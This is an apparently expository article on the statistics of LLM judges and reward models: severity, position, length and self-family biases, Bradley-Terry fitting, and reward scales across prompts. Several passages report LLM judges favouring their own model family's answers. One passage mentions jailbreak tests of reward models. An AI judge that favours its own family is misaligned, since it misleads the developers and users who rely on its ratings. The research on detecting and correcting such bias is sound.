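Suppose two comments are equally hateful, but a judge's odds of choosing a more hateful answer are 1.25 times the expected odds for the group in the first comment and 0.8 times the expected odds for the group in the second. In a direct comparison, the judge would pick the first comment as more hateful 61% of the time.

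The analysis has no term for a judge's view of an individual comment, so this effect is left in the residuals. It is the effect most relevant to pairwise comparisons because it never cancels. The correlation of 0.916 limits how large the effect can be for the nine models together, but not for any one model.

### How much disagreement would remain

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides a way to estimate how much LLM judges differ in severity. Sunkavalli fixed the audit's hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' marks correlated with the human marks at between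 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in marks does not affect a correlation. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the mark range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

Pairwise comparison would remove differences in judges' severity, which accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the ENEM marks, but not their disagreements about particular essays, which accounted for another 14.3%. These disagreements have a standard deviation of about 59 points for one essay, and so about 83 points for the gap between two. The gaps a judge is supposed to measure, those the judges agree on between essays on the same topic, have a standard deviation of 166 points, about twice as large.

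Discrimination would not cancel either. On two of the English sets, all eleven judges spread the essays less widely than trained raters did, but the pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

Companies also replace their models, and each new version is a new rater. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity, with the largest shift, 133 points, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Agreement with human marks changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same. The agreement statistic partly depends on severity, so these changes do not prove that the versions also disagree about particular essays. Plain correlations with human marks changed by 0.03 at most, but two versions can correlate equally well with human marks and still rank essays differently.

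### Pairs and direct scores from the same model

If removing severity were all that mattered, LLM judges should do better comparing texts in pairs than marking them directly. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on campaign advertisements, speeches in US congressional hearings and survey answers about immigration. Five open-weight models either gave each text a mark from 1 to 9 or compared texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The standard was Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons.

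Pairs did better than plain marks, which tended to bunch. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible mark before it outputs one, and the average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities, did as well as pairs or better when the instructions included five examples. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model, the rank correlations with the human scores were:

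| Texts | Pairs | Weighted direct marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Licht and colleagues contrast this with human raters, who are more accurate when they compare texts in pairs. The difference is less surprising because one model scored all the texts in each test, so its severity moved every mark by the same amount and could not affect the order. Pairwise comparison protects against severity when different raters see different objects, as on Chatbot Arena. The same model's scores also had smaller errors with pairs than with weighted marks on two of the three sets, which matters to anyone who uses the distances between scores as well as their order.

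### A reliable scale that people do not share

A panel of LLM judges can produce a precise scale that differs from the human one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the many-facet model once to ratings from eight people and once to ratings from 17 small open-weight models, all of the same 1,600 news summaries. The separation reliability was 0.859 for the people and 0.948 for the models. At these reliabilities, scores from two panels that measured the same thing should correlate at about 0.90, but the actual correlation was 0.37.

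Weak judges explain part of this. With only the three expert humans and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. Agreement about which ratings are difficult did not improve. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard for a panel if the panel's ratings were further than usual from the fitted model's predictions. Checking a summary's facts against the source was hard for the LLMs in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while judging its coherence was hard for the LLMs in 35% and for people in 57%. Severity cannot produce this pattern, because the fitted model already accounts for it.

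A single judge may not keep the same scale when its instructions change slightly. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions for seven judges with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. Their model gives each version of the instructions its own discrimination, so it is not a Rasch model. No judge met their standards of consistency and reliability on all 20 criteria for judging text and images. On images, the estimated reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96 even though the ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings.

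They also found that an LLM judge's highest- and lowest-rated outputs were usually further apart on its scale than people's were, and concluded that LLMs exaggerate differences in quality. However, a judge that rarely gives top and bottom marks would show the same pattern, because only extreme outputs would receive them.

### Bradley-Terry with terms for the judge

Pairwise verdicts have biases of their own. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews many that researchers have found in LLM judges, including preferences for answers in a particular position, longer answers, rich formatting and answers that cite invented references. Some judges also follow what they are told is the majority opinion, or change their verdict when they see a well-known model's name. One earlier test of six biases found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

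An analyst can add such effects to the Bradley-Terry model, in the way that Arena adds style. If a judge sees A first and B second, then

logit of preferring A = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + γ + β(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>) + λ(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)

Here γ is the advantage of coming first, *x* is the length of an answer, and *f* is 1 if the answer comes from the judge's own family of models and 0 if it does not. The coefficient λ is the judge's *affinity* for its own family. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model of this kind to verdicts on MT-Bench, together with direct marks for the same benchmark:

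| Term | Estimate in logits | Printed 95% interval | First answer's share if otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming first, γ | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| Being longer by one standard deviation, β | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Belonging to the judge's family, λ | +0.411 | none | 60% |

The affinity is worth about 71 Elo points, but only the length effect is well supported as printed. Katoch and colleagues treat the preference for the second position as confirmed, but its interval includes zero and isn't centred on the estimate. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign. If it were −0.076, the interval would be centred on −0.165 and the effect would be significant.

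The affinity has no interval and, more seriously, the votes may not determine its size. Katoch and colleagues describe the verdicts as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 is the only judge, *f* never changes for a given model, so anyone could add 0.411 to λ, subtract 0.411 from the score of every OpenAI model, and get exactly the same predictions. Only the fitting method's penalty on large parameters would then determine how much of OpenAI's lead counts as affinity. The results also include a spread of position bias "across judges", which implies that there was more than one, but Katoch and colleagues do not explain who the others were.

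The corrections also seem to go in the wrong direction. A judge that favours its own family inflates that family's scores, so removing the favour should lower them, but Katoch and colleagues report that models affiliated with the provider received the largest *upward* corrections. Other terms could outweigh the affinity, but not easily. Assuming the average position effect, even if these models had always appeared in the less favoured first position, their answers would also need to be about 1.5 standard deviations shorter than their opponents' to cancel an affinity of 0.411. A sign error in the affinity or in the description of the corrections seems more likely.

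The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed places. The correction therefore matters, but the correlation doesn't show which ranking is better. In a simulation where the true order was known, the corrected model recovered it from fewer comparisons than win rates or average marks did. The simulation did not include a plain Bradley-Terry fit, so it cannot separate the benefit of the bias terms from the benefit of using a statistical model at all.

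### Which biases the votes can identify

Position is the easiest bias to estimate, because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea of a position term to 1977 and notes that the comparison design determines whether the term can be estimated. If A always appears first, an analyst cannot tell whether A wins because it is better or because the judge favors first answers. The MT-Bench data partly have this weakness, since one model, claude-v1, appeared second far more often than first.

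Bias is harder to correct when it concerns a feature that stays with an object. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons then reveal only an *apparent quality*, the object's real quality plus the judge's reaction to the feature. For example, if essay A is longer than essay B and the judge prefers A by half a logit, A may be better, the judge may like length, or both. On a leaderboard, a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the votes do contain information about the judge's reaction to length. But a model may write more on the prompts where it has more to contribute, and the length coefficient will then include some of that quality as if it were bias.

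Affinity raises the same difficulty. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge may prefer its own text because the text is better. Comparing judges helps only partly. Suppose a GPT judge puts a GPT model 0.8 logits above a Claude model, and a Claude judge puts it 0.2 logits below. The judges' affinities for their own models then add up to 1 logit. If the affinities are equal, the GPT model is truly 0.3 logits ahead. If only the Claude judge has an affinity, the GPT model is 0.8 logits ahead, and if only the GPT judge has one, the Claude model is 0.2 logits ahead. The analyst needs an assumption or an outside standard to choose among these possibilities.

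*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how LLM judges rank their own models' answers with how the other judges rank those answers. The judges ranked seven models' answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Even judges whose own answers were among the weakest did this. The measure slightly overstates the favouritism, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other models' answers down. If all judges did so equally, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.05 positions.

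*Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores as the standard and finds a less uniform pattern. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama models underrated theirs on faithfulness. Adjusting for how each judge responds to length barely changed the estimates. A single affinity coefficient for all judges would hide these differences. The estimates also depend on treating human scores as unbiased, although people respond to length and formatting too.

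### Does modelling a bias restore invariance?

Scores can remain invariant despite a judge effect if the effect is the same for every object, as with severity. They can also remain invariant when a judge has a constant preference for the first position, provided the design lets the analyst separate that preference from quality.

Length is a harder case because correcting for it changes what the score measures. The corrected score estimates how often a judge would prefer A to B if A's and B's answers were equally long. That score will be the same for all judges only if length was the main thing they disagreed about. If two judges respond to length differently, each needs its own length coefficient, and even then the shared scores will be wrong if the judges disagree about accuracy or style.

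Affinity is a rater's effect on particular objects, which specific objectivity rules out. An affinity term measures how much the gap between two language models changes with the judge. The remaining scores compare the language models free of this effect only if the judges agree once the term is included. In the most general form, every judge has a separate affinity for every language model, so each judge has its own scale and the statistical model can fit any disagreement between them. The common score is then an average over the judges that happened to take part.

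An analyst could therefore test whether correction makes judges agree by estimating the scores from some judges, correcting them, and checking whether they predict the verdicts of a judge from another family. Katoch and colleagues do not report such a test. Sunkavalli's trial of calibration comes closest. Adjusting each judge by its average difference from human marks on 100 essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and also adjusting the unit reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error is in the human marks, but much of the disagreement concerned particular essays, and adjusting the zero or the unit cannot remove it.

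Correcting for a bias that is absent can also make results less accurate. In a simulation in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* where the judge had no bias, a plain Bradley-Terry fit found 86% of the best objects. The bias-aware model found 79%, because it used some of the votes to estimate effects that did not exist.

Developers often use a panel of judges instead of correcting a single judge. This reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own model family but does not remove it. Suppose four judges from four families each favour models from their own family by 0.411 logits. Averaging their judgements gives each of those families an advantage of about 0.10 logits, or 18 Elo points, over a model from a fifth family with no judge on the panel. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all four judges share, such as one for longer answers.

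## Reward models trained on pairwise preferences

A reward model mostly scores responses from the *policy*, the language model that the developer wants to improve. Its training data contain far fewer comparisons per response than a leaderboard has per model. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast Chatbot Arena, where 130 models shared 1.7 million votes, with typical reward training, where raters compare each response only once, with one other response to the same prompt.

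### The training loss

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward that the network gives to response *y* to prompt *x*. If a rater preferred response *y*⁺ to response *y*⁻, the loss for that comparison is

−ln σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

Here σ(*d*) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's verdict, so a low loss means the rewards make the observed verdicts probable. With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

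Now add to every reward a number *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. The difference becomes

[*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*⁻) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)

and the loss stays the same. Rewards of 102 and 101 fit the verdict exactly as well as 2 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore describe the model as underdetermined, since every choice of *c*(*x*) gives an equally good reward model. With 10,000 prompts and two responses to each, the verdicts concern 10,000 differences and leave 10,000 constants free. No chain of comparisons connects one prompt with another, so the data put no two prompts on a common scale.

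### What links one prompt to another

A reward model's scores look comparable across prompts because the same network weights produce all of them. Suppose the network learns from programming prompts that each error lowers an answer's score by half a logit. If it applies this rule everywhere, a six-error answer to one prompt will score two logits below a two-error answer to another, although no rater compared them. Sharing weights can also make scores misleading across prompts. If raters prefer longer answers on most prompts, a correct one-word answer to an easy question may score below a mediocre essay on a hard one.

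Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that the constants can be partly predicted from the prompt. They had five language models answer each of 4,000 prompts 32 times, and averaged the rewards for each prompt and model. They then fitted a linear formula to half the prompts to predict these averages from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. On the other half, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variance for one reward model, depending on which language model wrote the answers. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning one pretrained network on many prompts, with few responses to each, pushes it towards a single scale.

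Even if the constant a reward model adds to every score for a prompt is predictable, it can be wrong. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared reward models with human ratings on two public NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the rewards of six models, but no detectable share of the variance in the human ratings. On HelpSteer, they accounted for 26% of the variance in the human ratings and 45% to 65% in the rewards of the 18 models tested there. Reward models also gave lower average scores on longer HelpSteer2 prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings barely differed.

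Some of the variation in reward between prompts is genuine, however. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the responses to each prompt into two halves and correlated the average reward of one half with the average human rating of the other. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31, which is low, but the human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38 with each other.

### What each use needs

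In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This only requires rewards that put the answers to each prompt in the right order.

Reinforcement learning needs more. The developer usually adjusts the policy to earn high rewards while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures that movement. For one prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the starting policy's probability of response *y* and π(*y*) the new policy's. The developer chooses π to maximise

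*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − λ Σ π(*y*) ln [ π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ]

where the second sum is the KL divergence and λ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/λ</sup> / *Z*, with *Z* = Σ π₀(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/λ</sup>

Solving this for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = λ ln [*Z* π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]. Substituting that into *J*, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

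*J* = λ ln *Z* − λ Σ π(*y*) ln [ π(*y*) / π\*(*y*) ]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the best policy. Adding *c* to every reward for the prompt multiplies both the numerator of π\* and *Z* by e<sup>*c*/λ</sup>, and the constant cancels. For two responses A and B,

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] × e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/λ</sup>

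The policy depends on differences in reward divided by λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer can correct rewards that are on the wrong scale by tuning λ. But a single λ cannot correct a scale that varies from prompt to prompt. If the same gap in quality produces twice the gap in reward on programming prompts as on poetry prompts, the policy will move further from its starting point on programming prompts.

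Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample a group of answers to each prompt, subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do rewards of 100, 102 and 110. This removes the prompt's origin and unit but keeps the relative spacing of the answers. It also removes information about the size of the differences. In a group of two, rewards 0.01 logits apart become −1 and 1, as do rewards 5 logits apart, so a near tie can influence training as much as a clear difference.

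A method that compares only responses to the same prompt does not need to link scores across prompts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, fits Bradley-Terry scores separately to the attempts at each task and re-centres them, because the later steps use only their relative values.

Other uses of rewards pool responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 and 1.2 to answers A and B to a programming prompt, and 0.8 and −1.2 to poems C and D, written for another prompt. Adding 1.5 to both poems' rewards changes their origin but fits the verdicts equally well. Doubling the poems' rewards changes their unit, so it also changes the predicted probability that C is preferred to D.

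| Use | Original rewards | Poems raised by 1.5 | Poems doubled | What the use needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer to each prompt | A and C | A and C | A and C | Order within a prompt |
| Train with a KL penalty: odds of C over D if λ = 1 and they start level | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 | Differences within a prompt, in a fixed unit |
| Normalise within each prompt: values for C and D | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | Relative spacing within a prompt |
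| Keep the best half of all responses | A and B | A and C | A and C | A common origin and unit |
| Accept every response above 1 | A and B | A, B and C | A, B and C | A common origin and unit |
| Average for programs minus average for poems | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | A common origin and unit |

Keeping the best half requires only a single ranking of all the responses, since applying the same increasing transformation to every reward would leave the selection unchanged. But when each prompt's reward scale has its own origin and unit, the rewards don't provide such a ranking.

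Average rewards are safer to compare when two policies answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant cancels from the difference. The unit still matters, since prompts with larger reward gaps count for more. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the riskier case by giving five policies different mixes of prompts in 20 ways. They compared each ranking by average reward with the ranking from the full set of prompts. Depending on the reward model, from 0 to 12 of the 20 rankings differed.

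Developers sometimes combine several reward models in an *ensemble*, and may take the lowest reward as a cautious estimate. Suppose model 1 gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and model 2 gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for both. If model 2's constant for this prompt rises by 5, its rewards become 5 and 6, and A has the higher minimum. If the constant instead falls by 5, its rewards become -5 and -4, and B has the higher minimum. All three versions of model 2 fit the verdicts equally well. Ranking A and B by their mean rewards gives the same result in every version, because the constant shifts both means equally.

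Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum across an ensemble of reward models is meaningless when each model can add its own constant to every reward on a prompt. They remove this freedom with a small penalty on (*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))², which pulls the midpoint of each training pair towards zero. Ensemble members then share an origin on each prompt, so their rewards can be compared with each other. Rewards still can't be used to compare quality across prompts, because a pair of excellent answers gets the same midpoint as a pair of terrible ones.

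### Selecting responses across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to test whether developers can make scores comparable across prompts. They split human ratings of pairs of responses into two training targets, the difference between the two ratings and their average. One model learned both targets, a second learned the correct differences but with the averages shuffled among prompts, and a third learned only the differences. A fourth used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Each model then scored 1,512 responses to 378 other prompts, and they kept the 30% that it scored highest. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4.

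| Training | Correct order within a prompt | Average rating of the responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Differences and correct averages | 68.1% | 3.22 |
| Differences and shuffled averages | 66.4% | 3.14 |
| Differences only | 65.0% | 3.16 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 66.8% | 3.04 |

The first and last versions were almost equally good at choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, and the 0.02-point difference could be due to chance. The difference was 0.18 points when they chose among responses to different prompts. This may be partly because ratings contain more information than verdicts, but a general advantage from that information should also have appeared within prompts.

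A second experiment used four responses to each training prompt. The version without a target for the average ranked responses within prompts most accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But when used for filtering, it kept responses with a lower average rating, 3.23 against 3.35. A developer who chose between the two by pairwise accuracy, the usual test, would have picked the worse filter.

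The prompt constants in existing reward models also helped select higher-rated responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each reward the average reward of 12 other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the order within prompts. This lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. So the shared weights had made rewards partly comparable across prompts, although the loss did not require this.

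That link may not hold on other data. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The two datasets contain responses from different sources, so some of the increase may reflect better answers. Better selection also has not been shown to improve the policy. The researchers found no difference between policies trained on data filtered with the subtraction and those trained on data filtered without it.

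Training on absolute feedback is another way to supply the link. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learned levels of user satisfaction from real conversations. On 948 responses with positive or negative feedback, it was better than reward models with a Bradley-Terry loss at giving comparable scores across conversations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such advantage on HelpSteer, where the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the six main models. The feedback on the 948 responses came from the same kind of source as *WildReward*'s training data, which could explain the difference.

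Absolute ratings also depend on the rater's severity, a problem that pairwise comparison was meant to solve. In HelpSteer, one person rated each response, so a severe rater lowers the response's training target. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes both the rater's severity and the prompt's level, which remain in an absolute rating.

A scorer can also seem accurate across prompts but be poor at ranking responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an LLM judge on 5,000 Arena prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response it scored highest captured 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly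 raised this share from 21% to 61%. One reason is that the judge's coarse scores had tied 67% of pairs.

### Responses from a new policy

Training changes the policy, and the new policy may write responses unlike any that raters compared. In Rasch's terms, these responses lie outside the frame of reference. To measure how reward models behave on such responses, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preferences. For each size, they pretrained five networks that differed only in their random starting values and data samples, then fine-tuned each one five times. Within each size, the reward models had almost the same accuracy on new comparisons from the original source, with a standard deviation below one percentage point for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

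Yet when two reward models from different pretrained networks each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on the summaries, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It fell most with a small KL penalty and between models from different pretrained networks. These comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so different constants added to the models' rewards cannot explain the disagreement. The preferences had not determined the reward differences between responses outside the original set.

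Ensembles, particularly those of separately pretrained networks, reduced the damage but did not prevent it. All members sometimes made the same mistake, such as rewarding a wordy answer that did not address the question.

### When raters disagree

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula much as Andrich did, by assuming that the difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses has the same logistic distribution for all pairs and prompts.

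This makes the reward's unit depend on how much raters disagree. Suppose two programs are as far apart in quality as two poems, but raters' biases spread twice as widely for poems. If the programs' rewards differ by 1 logit, the poems' rewards differ by only 0.5 logits. With λ = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the better program relative to the worse one by 2.7, but those of the better poem by only 1.6.

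Uneven attention can also break the formula. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies the cycle condition to raters who examine some comparisons more closely than others. Suppose A is one logit above B and B is one logit above C, but raters give half as much attention to comparing A with C, which shrinks the measured gap from 2 logits to 1. No single set of rewards then reproduces all three results. Votes shaped by habit can fit the formula perfectly and still distort the reward. If inattentive raters always fall back on a familiar format, the fitted reward includes their preference for that format, which cannot be separated from considered judgement using the votes alone.

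*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters whose answers change with time, wording or order. This should reduce the effect of careless votes, but it would not resolve a disagreement between consistent raters, such as the earlier one over accuracy and clarity.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* for anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons, equally common pairs and a separate score for each response, the rewards fitted to such a pool rank responses by *Borda count*, the average share of votes that a response wins against the others. The proof uses the equation for Bradley-Terry scores given earlier. Each response's predicted wins must match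 its actual wins, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

The Borda count depends on which other responses are available. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
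| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If raters compare only A and B, A leads by 0.20 logits. Adding C puts B ahead by 0.53 logits, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45% and A comes first.

Pooling comparisons also discards how strongly each rater prefers an answer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. Suppose 80% of students value an answer at 1 without the grant and 0.9 with it, while the other 20% value it at 0 without the grant and 10 with it. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average value, 2.72 against 0.80, but 80% of students prefer the other answer,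 so the reward model will score the one with the grant 1.39 logits lower.

More votes do not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average values from comparisons alone. Except for some unusual distributions, Borda count does recover that order when the raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The grant example does not meet this condition because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other.

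To see the effect on real data, they used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested all three on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model's reward mixed two criteria because the dataset was designed to include both.

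Few studies have directly tested reward models with separate pools of raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares how well models' reasons for their verdicts match human reasons. The models' rankings on two benchmarks with different raters correlated at 0.85. However, the second benchmark covered only creative writing, so the prompts changed along with the raters. The correlation also describes only the order of the models on a measure of reasoning, so it does not show that a model would give the same rewards if trained on the other group's votes.

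### The case for order

Sun and colleagues argue that if the developer only wants the best response, any increasing transformation of the true reward will find it, so a reward model does not need to reproduce the probabilities of verdicts. It only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a requirement they call *order consistency*. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to pursue this, and they propose a simpler one. They train a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without giving it the opposing response, and use the logit of that prediction as the reward.

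They tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. A larger existing reward model labeled the comparisons in place of raters, with random errors in 5% to 38% of the labels. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the larger model scored that pick. The classifier generally did better, whatever the number of comparisons, and its results worsened less as errors became more common. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

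This is good evidence for best-of-*n* sampling, where only order matters, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps also matters. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 10. If the responses start out equally likely and λ is 1, training on the first set gives the best response a probability of 67%, and training on the second gives it more than 99.9%. A developer could reduce the effect of the rewards with a larger λ, but would still have no reason to think that equal gaps in reward meant equal improvements.

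The classifier's reward also depends on which responses were paired. A good response paired with an excellent one is labeled a loser, even if it is better than the winners of other pairs. When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, every prompt has one winner and one loser, so the labels contain no information about which prompts received better answers. Sun and colleagues define order consistency to cover responses to different prompts, but comparisons within prompts cannot establish how those responses rank against each other.

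### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues therefore propose *cross-prompt comparisons*, in which raters judge whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt. These comparisons could supply the missing links between prompts. Their main argument, however, is about accuracy. Two responses from one policy to the same prompt are often similar, and raters make more mistakes when the difference is small.

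Suppose the quality of responses to each prompt follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and raters choose the better response with probability σ(difference). They are right about 67.5% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt. If average quality also varies between prompts, with variance 3, the total variance is 4, and accuracy rises to about 77.8% for responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least as high across prompts as within them for a wider class of symmetric distributions with one peak, provided that raters' accuracy rises with the difference and levels off.

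In one set of experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses than those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar, and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. With randomly chosen pairs, the gain was closer to that for similar responses.

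Sun and colleagues simulated the rater with a reward model, which scores every response and so can compare any two. If the model had learned from comparisons within prompts, its comparisons across prompts would partly reflect the arbitrary constant it adds to each prompt's scores. A person may find comparisons across prompts much harder, such as judging whether a poem is better as a poem than a tax answer is as a tax answer. The researchers also evaluated the results within prompts, so they did not test whether cross-prompt comparisons put different prompts on a common scale.

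Comparing responses to different prompts also makes invariance harder to achieve, because a rater's attitude to the topic no longer cancels as it does when both responses answer the same prompt. If a rater's liking for poetry adds *g*<sub>poem</sub> to a response's score and their liking for tax advice adds *g*<sub>tax</sub>, the logit of preferring a poem to tax advice includes *g*<sub>poem</sub> − *g*<sub>tax</sub>. Raters might also prefer a modest answer to a hard question over a perfect answer to an easy one, or the reverse. Before using such comparisons for filtering, a developer would need to check that the prompts' effects on scores differ by the same amounts in different groups of raters.

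### Distributions and separate rewards

Instead of a single number, a reward model can output a range of possible values for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the network gives response A a mean μ<sub>A</sub> and a standard deviation *d*<sub>A</sub>, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(*d*<sub>A</sub>² + *d*<sub>B</sub>²) )

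where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With a difference of 1 between the means, A wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. The model can therefore represent a pair that divides raters without moving the two means together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also gives each response a distribution, and derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case.

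Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread of each response's estimated values to detect hidden context. They calculate the share of the variance in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. On the HH dataset, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for both together, so the measure picked up the mixing of two criteria. Another version of the method estimates a probability for each of a set of fixed values. When the researchers judged responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution instead of the mean, the share of jailbreaks in which the model ranked the harmful answer higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

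The spread does not show who disagrees or why. The formula also treats the values of A and B as independent, but a rater who likes one accurate answer will probably like another. Verdicts do not show how strongly anyone feels, so the fitted distribution partly reflects the assumed shape of the curve.

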